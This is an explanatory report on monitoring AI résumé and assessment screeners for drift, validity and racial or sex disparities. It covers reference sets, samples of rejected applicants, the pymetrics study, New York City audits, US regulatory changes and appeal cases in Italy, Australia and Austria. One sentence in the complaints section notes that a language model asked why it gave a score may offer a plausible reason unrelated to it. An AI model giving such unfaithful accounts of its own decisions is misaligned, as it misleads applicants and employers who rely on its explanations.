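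Other evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which giving applicants access to ChatGPT reduced screening accuracy by 4% to 9%. It also cites a field experiment in which a writing aid that did not use generative AI increased jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. These findings are compatible, because correcting spelling can stop a good worker from being underrated, while having AI write the whole application can remove useful information about the applicant.

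A theoretical paper, *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), models applicants who differ in how well they can manipulate what they report. As those differences grow, the benefit an employer can get from the reports shrinks towards zero under any screening rule, however complex. The result doesn't show how close real applicants are to that point, but it suggests that retraining the screener on the same kind of text has limits.

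An employer can watch for this by tracking the features its screener rewards, such as matches with the wording of the advertisement. A sudden rise is a reason to check whether those features still predict good results in interviews or work samples. The employer should not make the new scores its baseline without this check, because the PSI would return to nearly zero even if the screener were still rewarding text that no longer predicts good results. If a feature has stopped predicting them, the employer needs other evidence, such as a short supervised task done without AI.

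### A fixed set of reference applications

Applicants' text changes, and so does the language model that processes it. In the name-swap test described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that the oldest OpenAI model favored white names, the later GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.6 percentage points, and the newest model showed no clear gap. A new version can also advance fewer or more candidates overall. If the old version advances 50% of candidates and the new one 37%, an employer that changes nothing else rejects 130 more candidates in every 1,000.

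A vendor's update to a finished hiring product might change results more or less than the differences Gao and colleagues found between separate models. The employer can measure the effect on its own screener by keeping a fixed set of applications and rescoring them all whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the prompt. Because the applications are identical each time, any difference in the results must come from the system.

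The employer has to compare the two versions' results application by application. Suppose both versions process the same 200 applications and each passes 100. If 30 applications switch from pass to fail and 30 switch from fail to pass, the pass rate is unchanged, but the new version has reversed 30% of the decisions. The employer should first run the old version twice, since some systems give different answers to the same application. If the two runs disagree on 4 applications and the new version disagrees with the old on 60, the update caused most of the difference.

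To check whether a new version is stricter overall, the employer can use the test that Gao and colleagues used for their pairs of names. Suppose 30 files change from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. The test ignores the 158 that stayed the same:

(|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 6.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the new version is probably stricter.

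A test set of only past applications shows whether decisions have changed, but not whether they have improved, so some of the applications need known correct answers. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* shows one way to build these, using pairs of résumés in which one candidate has one, two or three more of the relevant qualifications than the other. A screener that picks at random gets half of the pairs right. The pairs that differ by a single qualification are the most useful, because real applicants often differ by little. The paper also counts two kinds of mistake separately, choosing the wrong person and declining to choose when one candidate is clearly better.

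The set should also include several versions of each candidate's résumé. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented candidates with set levels of competence and wrote several résumés for each, changing the wording, structure and polish but not the qualifications. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the models they tested at identifying stronger candidates, with a validity of 0.78 on their measure, but rewriting the résumés reversed 29.6% of its decisions between pairs of candidates. Mistral-7B had a validity of 0.64, and rewriting reversed 41.4% of its decisions. These are small open models, and a commercial product might be less sensitive to presentation. But if a screener is this sensitive, testing an update on one résumé per candidate is not enough.

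More than one AI tool should be used to write some of the versions. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality. An update to the screener could therefore help applicants who use one writing tool and harm those who use another. Matching the screener to the writing tool doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, since *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that Claude and Gemini did not always do better on résumés written by the same model.

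The employer should keep the files private, because a vendor that has them could adjust its product to do well on them. It should also run the set every month in case the vendor changes something without notice. Over the years the applications will start to look dated. Adding new files each year solves this, as long as the originals stay in the set so that results remain comparable.

### Waiting for job performance

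Suppose a screener starts to fail in January. The people it passes start work in April and have their first annual review the following April, 15 months after the failure began. By then the screener may have turned away thousands of applicants.

Earlier results, such as interview ratings, job offers and whether new staff complete their probation, can help, but they measure job performance less directly and depend more on the judgment of whoever made the decision. Having few hires also makes it hard to check whether scores predict performance. HireVue's researchers found an average correlation of 0.24 between their scores and job performance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a correlation of that size, an employer needs performance records for about 130 hires. An employer that fills ten such jobs a year would need 13 years to make that many hires.

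### Checking the people the system rejected

Even perfect records of the people hired leave out everyone the screener rejected. This is called the selective labels problem, and the most direct solution is to assess some of the rejected applicants anyway.

Suppose a screener rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants. The employer puts a random 50 of the 900 through the full assessment and finds that 10 are suitable, which is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The best estimate is therefore that the screener rejected 180 suitable people, with a range of roughly 80 to 280.

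The employer can now estimate the share of suitable applicants that the screener found, which it could not calculate from records of its hires. If 60 of the 100 people who passed were suitable, the screener found 60 of about 240 suitable applicants, or 25%. Given the margin of error, the true figure is probably between 18% and 43%. An employer that looked only at those who passed would know that 60% of them were suitable and might well be satisfied with the screener.

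A sample of fifty people is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to track small changes. The employer would have to assess about 250 people to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. It would need about 290 in each period for a good chance of detecting a rise in the share from 20% to 30%, so most employers will have to combine data from several quarters.

The employer can make better use of 50 assessments by assessing a larger share of the people just below the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely, but it then has to weight the results by group size. Suppose 300 of the rejected applicants scored just below the cut-off and 600 scored far below it. The employer assesses 25 from each group and finds eight suitable people in the first and two in the second. The estimate is 32% of 300 plus 8% of 600, which is 144 suitable people. Applying the overall rate of 10 out of 50 to all 900 would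 give 180, which is too many.

The assessors should not know which candidates the screener rejected. Otherwise they may expect less of them and confirm the screener's decisions.

### A model that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

A random sample measures what the screener misses. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examined whether a model could also learn by choosing some applicants because it has little information about people like them. The study used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

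Li and colleagues built two models from applications in 2016 and 2017 and tried them on those from 2018 and early 2019. Both estimated the chance that the company would hire a person if it interviewed them. The standard model chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 30% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 24% with an uncertainty of 8 points. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives the first a score of about 34 and the second about 40, so it selects the second. As the company interviews more people with a similar background, the uncertainty falls and the bonus shrinks.

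By their estimates, the company would have hired 32% of the people chosen by the standard model and 27% of those chosen by the exploring model, compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose. The exploring model also chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the standard model.

These percentages are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated their results from those of similar applicants the company did interview. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data doesn't record. Li and colleagues could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting weak candidates, the people passed by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those passed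 by lenient ones, but they did no better. Any employer that assigns applications at random can run the same check cheaply.

Being hired also doesn't mean that an applicant is good at the job. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the first two years, only 296 had performance ratings, too few to train a model on.

Over the 16 months of real data, neither model showed clear signs of learning, so Li and colleagues simulated a larger change, keeping the real applicants but inventing their outcomes. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of being hired if interviewed rose steadily during 2018, reaching 100% by the end of the year, while other groups' chances stayed the same. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard model, which selected so few Black applicants at first that it had little data to learn from, though it eventually caught up. When white or Asian applicants'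 chances rose instead, the standard model learned much faster because it was already selecting many of them. When Black or Hispanic applicants' chances fell, the exploring model soon selected fewer of them but kept selecting a few, which would allow it to detect a recovery.

No real group of applicants changes that much in a year. Li and colleagues also retrained the standard model after every 100 applicants, but they note that companies commonly train a model once and keep using it. Such a model would have learned nothing from the change.

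An employer that uses exploration still needs the random sample. Exploration deliberately picks unusual applicants, so the share of them who prove suitable can't be applied to everyone the screener rejected. The employer also has to rely on a model to identify unfamiliar applicants. An employer with a simple vendor product can get much of the benefit from random advancement alone, which is also easier to explain.

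### The cost and fairness of random advancement

If a full assessment takes two hours of staff time, assessing 50 rejected applicants to find ten suitable people takes 100 hours, or ten hours for each suitable person. Among applicants who passed the screener, 60% are suitable, so finding each one takes a little over three hours. The employer spends the extra time to learn how often the screener rejects suitable people, and it also gains ten candidates it would have lost. It can save time by having recruiters read the rejected files without interviewing anyone, but this can't correct for a misleading résumé.

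The procedure's fairness depends mainly on whether the randomly chosen people take places from others. If the employer adds 50 assessments for them, nobody who passed the screener is worse off. If it has only 100 interview places and fills five by lottery, five people lose an interview they would otherwise have had and have some reason to object.

Their objection is weaker when the score is imprecise. HireVue's test-retest correlation is 0.72, so if half of candidates pass, about a quarter would get the opposite result on a second attempt. Most of those candidates are close to the cut-off, where luck already decides much of the outcome. An open lottery among them at least gives everyone the same chance. The objection is much stronger if the lottery replaces the employer's highest-scoring candidates or includes people who lack a legally required qualification. The employer can leave both groups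 out of the lottery, but the results then describe only the applicants who were in it.

An employer that asks randomly selected applicants to spend two hours on an assessment should be willing to hire them if they do well. Otherwise it is using their unpaid time to test its software. It should also use a computer to make the draw and keep a record of it, because a recruiter asked to pick at random may pick people he or she likes.

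### False alarms and review intervals

The more figures an employer watches, the more often one of them will look wrong by chance. Twenty checks a week at the usual 5% significance level produce about one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. Staff who investigate those and find nothing will soon stop investigating. If the employer acts only when the same check fails two weeks running, it can expect two or three false alarms a year, as long as one week's result doesn't affect the next. However, it will notice a real failure a week later. One bad result should be enough to act on when the problem can do harm quickly, such as a pass rate that falls to zero.

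Gao and colleagues dealt with the same problem by making each test stricter. They tested 14 models for racial bias, so they divided the 5% significance threshold by 14 and required a p-value below about 0.36%. At that threshold, two of the gaps they had found were no longer significant.

Combining all jobs into one figure also reduces false alarms, because the sample is larger, but it can hide a fault in a single job. Stanford HAI explains that in the pymetrics records, differences between groups appeared in many individual positions but vanished when the researchers pooled the positions. An employer can check jobs with many applicants one by one, and group jobs with few applicants if they use the same model and attract similar people.

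The interval between PSI calculations should depend on how many applications arrive. A weekly PSI for a job with 20 applicants is mostly noise. With 500 applications and ten bands, the index exceeds about 0.03 by chance only one time in twenty, so a value of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance. Comparing with the same season in the previous year also avoids an alarm every summer when graduates apply.

For a mid-sized employer, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

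| Check | When | Who receives the result | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in each score band and main input | Every 500 applications, and at least quarterly | Owner of the system in HR | A change beyond the simulated limit in two checks running |
| Reference applications | Before each version change, and monthly | Owner of the system in HR | More reversed decisions than between two runs of the old version |
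| Random sample of rejected applicants | Quarterly, with results combined over a year | Head of recruitment | A clear rise in the share who are suitable |
| Interview and probation results | Quarterly | Head of recruitment | High scorers no longer do better than low scorers |
| Performance of people hired | After each review cycle | Head of HR | No relation between score and performance once there are enough hires |

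The vendor can receive the same results, but it shouldn't be the only recipient, since it has a commercial reason to explain away bad ones. Whoever gets an alert needs the authority to stop using the score or direct contact with the person who has that authority. The employer should name a deputy and set a deadline for a reply. If nobody responds within, say, three working days, recruiters go back to reading applications without the score until somebody does.

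## Monitoring selection rates across groups

To find out whether its screener advances one group of applicants less often than another, an employer has to count how many people from each group applied for a job and how many of them the screener advanced. None of the checks described so far measure this. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on which applications the employer counts together.

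### The four-fifths rule

US employers usually compare groups by the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a screener advances 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted them in 1978 with three other federal bodies, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The law itself is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, not the guidelines. If a hiring method disproportionately excludes a racial group, Title VII requires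 the employer to show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective method that would exclude fewer people.

A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, so a ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out a violation.

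The ratio is also a poor guide when a screener passes nearly everyone or almost no one. If it advances 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of 0.84 satisfies the rule, yet the second group's rejection rate is four times the first's. If it advances 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, the ratio of 0.75 fails the rule, although the gap is only five people in every thousand. The employer should look at the rates as well as the ratio.

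### Why small groups need a significance test

Suppose 10 Black and 20 white applicants apply for a job, and the screener advances 4 of the Black applicants and 12 of the white applicants. The selection rates are 40% and 60%, so the ratio is 0.67. If one more Black applicant had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83, which satisfies the rule.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the employer can divide it by the amount of variation it would expect from chance:

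z = (difference in selection rates) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of all applicants who passed, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 16 of 30 applicants passing, z is about 1.0. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would produce a result beyond about one time in twenty, so this gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. If the groups had 100 and 200 applicants and the same pass rates, z would be 3.3, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

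Even 30 applicants in each group are too few to rely on the selection-rate ratio alone. If a screener gives both groups a 50% chance of passing, the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher will still fall below 0.8 more than a third of the time. With very large groups, significance tests pick up trivial differences, and the ratio helps identify them. If a screener advances 60% of 10,000 people in one group and 58% of 10,000 in another, the difference is statistically significant (z = 2.9), but the ratio is 0.97.

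A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 10 applicants in one group and 20 in the other, an employer would usually fail to detect a screener that truly favored one group by 20 percentage points.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues applied both tests to the records of pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments described at the start. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not edit or veto the findings.

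The researchers tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
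|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

In the paper, 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants were for positions that showed adverse impact against the applicant's group. 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants rather than applications.

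The models would have recommended about 40,000 more applications for those positions, 11,500 from Black applicants and 29,300 from Asian applicants, if they had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also gives a figure of nearly 40,000, but for the number of applications Black people sent to the affected positions. The estimate counts recommendations, so it doesn't mean that 40,000 people lost a job or an interview.

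Black women fared worse when the researchers combined race and sex. About 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35%. Part of the increase comes from the method, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which lowers every other group's ratio to that rate.

### How pooled figures hide a gap

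pymetrics had published its own analysis of many groups' selection rates and found no gap that would attract legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the positions, since the Black selection rate was then 90% of the white one. A simple example with two jobs shows how such a figure can hide a large gap.

| | Black applicants | Black applicants who pass | White applicants | White applicants who pass | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
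|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 800 | 560 (70%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Finance | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 0.33 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1.00 |

In finance, 80 fewer Black applicants pass than would at the white rate, and in the warehouse, 80 more do. The differences cancel out and the pooled rates are identical, but the warehouse results don't help a Black applicant for the finance job.

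Pooling can also create a gap between groups when no single job has one. Suppose the warehouse screener passes 70% of applicants from each group and the finance screener passes 20%. If 200 Black and 800 white people apply to the warehouse, and 800 Black and 200 white people apply to finance, the pooled rates are 30% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. The resulting ratio of 0.5 is due entirely to the difference in which jobs each group applied for.

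Grouping similar jobs can still hide disparities in single positions. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled positions by broad occupation, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8 in every group except architecture and engineering. An employer should therefore start with single positions. Courts also analyze these cases that way, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *New Stanford Study Reveals Bias In AI Hiring Tools*.

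Single positions often have too few applicants for a useful test. An employer that repeatedly fills the same job with the same model can combine those openings. Suppose each opening draws 10 Black and 40 white applicants, and the screener passes 3 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white applicants. The z-statistic for the difference in pass rates is 1.1 for one opening and 3.6 for ten openings combined. The employer should combine only openings for the same job and separate results from before and after any change to the model.

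### What the pymetrics records leave open

Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that they don't know what caused the gaps. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact.

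Distribution shift may explain the gaps in selection rates. A model that treats groups equally in the developer's test data may stop doing so when the real applicants are different, as may have happened with Amsterdam's welfare model. The gaps may also arise because the staff whom employers chose as examples of good workers were unrepresentative. Bommasani and colleagues did not compare the test data with the live applicants, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

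Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

The study could not measure validity, so it can't show whether an employer could have defended a particular model as job-related. Bommasani and colleagues also had no record of whom employers interviewed or hired, although few applicants below the cut-off are likely to have gone further.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers expect their counts to be too low, because they could not test positions where few people stated their race. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Of the 46% of applicants who gave a country, about a third gave the United States. For applicants outside the United States, the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

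### Rejected everywhere by the same vendor

Someone who applies to several employers may be assessed by the same vendor each time. pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person at every client. Bommasani and colleagues found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, which gives the same person the same score at both. Few applicants were scored by the same model twice, however, so most of the repeated rejections must have come from different models that weighed the same game results in similar ways.

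Even if every employer decided independently, some applicants would be rejected everywhere they applied. If four positions each reject 42% of applicants, the average in these records, independent decisions would reject about 3% (0.42⁴) from all four. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline using the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then compared it with the observed outcomes.

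Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. Repeated rejection was more common than the baseline at every number of applications. The 4% is only about 20 people, because 522 applied to exactly ten positions, while the 10% is about 3,600.

Some agreement between employers is reasonable. If a person lacks a skill that four similar jobs require, four careful recruiters working separately would all reject them, and rejections would exceed the baseline even without shared software. The study doesn't measure ability, so it can't distinguish such agreement from several models making the same mistake.

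For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of invented applicants rejected everywhere closely matched the baseline. This supports the idea that a shared vendor makes a difference, but less strongly than it first appears, because the economists had made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed the main legitimate reason for employers to agree.

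Pymetrics re-scored past applicants for the researchers, using 495 models for each person. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people don't apply to hundreds of jobs at random. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely among related jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

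An employer can't tell from its own records whether a vendor's models reject the same applicants everywhere, because it doesn't know where else they applied. Only the vendor, or a regulator with access to the vendor's data, can count these people. The employer can ask the vendor which other clients use the same model, how long the vendor reuses results and whether candidates can take the test again.

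### New York City's yearly audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer covered by the law may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

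The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The law also doesn't require any test of validity, and a screener that gave out random scores would probably have a ratio close to 1.

For tools that produce a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Two groups of equal size might each have half their members above the median, while 13% of one group and 7% of the other reach the top tenth. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the auditor would report 1.0.

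The audits may also repeat the pooling error. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say its worked example appears to merge all of it. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, about an audit of the pymetrics assessments for Local Law 144, says that candidates of different sexes and races have "nearly equal chances of advancing". This can be true overall even when there are large gaps in particular jobs. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. She also said that buyers tend to accept an audit at face value.

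Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

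In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers comply.

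### Changes within the year

A yearly average can hide a sudden change. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a job every month, and for nine months the screener passes half of each group. In October the vendor updates the model, which then passes 35% of Black applicants but still passes 50% of white applicants.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
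|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| October to December | 105 of 300 (35%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Whole year | 555 of 1,200 (46%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 0.93 |

The yearly ratio of 0.93 satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the screener has been failing it for three months. If the employer completed its audit in September, it might not commission another until the following September. By then, the new version would have passed about 165 fewer Black applicants than the old one would have.

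An employer that checked every month would have slightly more than a 50% chance of finding a significant gap after the first month, and about an 86% chance after combining two months of data. It might investigate after one bad month and suspend the score if the next month's data confirms the gap. For jobs with fewer applicants, it may need to combine a quarter's data or rely on the fixed reference applications described earlier to detect the update.

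Two groups can have the same selection rate even if the screener rejects more suitable people from one than from the other. An employer can check for this by comparing the groups' results in its random sample of rejected applicants. Bana also recommends taking such a sample regularly.

### The federal retreat from adverse-impact enforcement

The federal government is abandoning much of the guidance behind the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the parts of the Uniform Guidelines that allow liability based on unequal effects alone rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. National Law Review points out that this is the executive branch's legal position, not a court decision.

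The Labor Department removed its version of the guidelines with effect from October 26, 2026. Ten days earlier, the EEOC had sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its own version, which is the one that matters most to private employers. The EEOC's agenda projected that the rule would appear in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. On October 28 the commission also voted 2–1 to withdraw its guidance on applicants' criminal records, which Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) describes as the latest step in its retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. (Disparate impact is another name for adverse impact.)

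These changes leave Title VII in place. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The article also warns that withdrawing the guidelines would remove a protection for employers, who can currently defend a test by showing that they validated it as the guidelines describe.

Monitoring could become harder if employers stop collecting the data. *Another Rescission Mission* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep records for analyzing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Some state and local requirements would remain. Employers not covered by them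 could lawfully stop asking applicants for this information, but then neither they nor anyone investigating a complaint against them could calculate an impact ratio.

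## Answering challenges from applicants and courts

Monitoring compares groups of applications, so it can miss a mistake that affects only a few people. An applicant with six years of experience may be the first to discover that the software recorded none. Her complaint helps only if the employer can find out what happened to her application and change the result.

### What an employer needs to answer a complaint

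Suppose a résumé screener gives this applicant 41 out of 100, and the cut-off is 50. A useful record of her case would look like this:

| Record | Example | What the employer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original application | Résumé received March 3 | Check what she sent |
| Inputs the model received | Experience: 0 years | Find errors made before scoring |
| Version in use | Model 4.2, prompt 17, cut-off 50 | Run the same calculation again |
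| Result | Score 41, not advanced | Confirm that the rerun matches |
| Human action | Recruiter did not open the file | See whether a person made any judgment |
| Person who can reverse it | Recruitment manager | Change the outcome while the job is open |

The saved inputs show that the software misread the dates on the applicant's résumé. The employer reruns the old version and gets 41 again, then corrects her experience to six years and gets 58, so the misreading decided the result. If the vendor had kept only a newer version, which gave her original file 52, the employer couldn't have told whether the first score came from an error or from the older model. Pymetrics ran into a related problem when it re-scored past applicants.

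The employer also has to give her a reason she can understand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company has to explain which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. One way to explain this is to show how different data would have changed the result, such as "With six years of experience you would have passed." This doesn't show that six years of experience makes anyone better at the job, which is a question of validity.

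An employer that screens applicants with a language model should rerun the application with one detail changed rather than ask the model why it gave the score. The model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score.

Many employers may not be able to do any of this. Flanagan (2026) writes in *When You Can't Explain a Rejection, You Own the Risk* that recruiters usually can't reconstruct how a score came about because nobody asked the vendor before launch. He bases this on his company's work with hiring teams and gives no figures.

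### Italy's teacher assignments

In 2016, following a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts around the country. The program matched teachers to vacancies based on their points and preferences. Many teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while colleagues with fewer points got posts closer to home.

Gilda, a teachers' union, asked for the source code. The ministry refused, and in 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered it to hand the code over. Experts who examined the code for the union found a sprawling program, written in COBOL and C, that was unsuitable for maintenance or evaluation.

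Even clear code would not have shown why a teacher received a particular posting. If a teacher with 80 points misses a post in Naples that goes to someone with 60, the second teacher may have had a legal priority, or the ministry may have filled the post in an earlier phase with different rules. To tell a lawful result from an error, the ministry needs each teacher's points, preferences and priorities, and a list of the vacancies left when the program reached that teacher.

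In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers in judgment 2270. It allowed public bodies to use algorithms only if the people affected can find out how the algorithm decides and judges can review it fully. In judgments that December, the court added that a person must be able to check and overrule the automated result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate.

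The rulings helped the teachers who sued but did not ban automated assignment. The ministry has continued to use software for later rounds, including an online procedure for supply teachers since 2021. Teachers found the faults in the 2016 results, so that program is better described as never having worked properly than as having stopped working.

### Promotions at Services Australia

Services Australia, the agency that pays most of the country's welfare benefits, used automated selection in a large promotion round. Candidates took psychometric tests, filled in questionnaires and recorded video answers. Some of the agency's employees who were not promoted asked for a review by the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who handles such disputes in the public service.

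A promotion review committee compares the person promoted with the person who objected and decides who has the stronger claim to the job. It doesn't need to work out how the software reached its result. In 2021–22, committees overturned 11 of the agency's promotion decisions, and the Commissioner warned agencies that automated tools do not always select the best candidates.

The 11 cases don't show the error rate, because only existing public servants can ask for this kind of review, and only some of the unsuccessful ones did. Outside applicants had no equivalent route, even if the same tests had assessed them just as badly.

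The reviews changed who got the promotions but did not stop agencies from using the tools. A review committee cannot switch off an agency's software, and the Commissioner responded with guidance on how to use automated selection. An agency that corrects only the cases it loses can therefore repeat the same mistake in its next round.

### Austria's scoring of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. People with at least a 66% chance of three months' work in the next seven months went into the high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. The AMS intended the groups to guide what support people received, with most of the expensive training going to the middle group.

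The research firm that built the model, a logistic regression, published part of it in 2018. In the published version, being a woman had a weight of −0.14, which multiplies the odds of finding work by about 0.87. A man with an estimated chance of 68% would be in the high group, while a woman with the same record would have an estimated chance of about 65% and be in the middle group.

The AMS defended the weight as a description of the labor market, in which women find work less often, and said its advisers would make the final decision. The woman in this example might get more help than the man, but the same weight would move other women from the middle group into the low one, where they would lose access to some training.

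In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority found no sufficient legal basis for the system and therefore prohibited the AMS from using it from January 2021, when it was due to start nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that a score can count as an automated decision if advisers rely on it heavily, even though an adviser formally decides. The lower court therefore had to determine how much advisers would rely on the score.

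The 2023 ruling did not settle whether the AMS could lawfully use the model. Regulators interrupted the system while it was being tested, and the nationwide launch planned for January 2021 did not take place, so this was not a failure in routine use. No court found that the model's predictions had become worse.

An employer facing the same question can check its own records to see how much people rely on a score. If recruiters opened 500 files that the screener rejected and advanced 40 of them, they exercised some judgment. If they advanced none, or never opened the files, the employer can hardly claim that a person made the decision.

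### iTutorGroup's age cut-off

In the United States, an applicant produced some of the clearest evidence against a hiring system by testing it herself. iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online to students in China, rejected her application immediately. She then applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. The company denied wrongdoing. It settled in 2023, agreeing to pay the rejected applicants a total of $365,000 and accepting conditions on any future hiring in the United States. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

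iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by the time of the settlement, so the case ended the alleged practice there. The rule the EEOC described would have worked exactly as someone wrote it, and the case is therefore not an example of a learned model that deteriorated.

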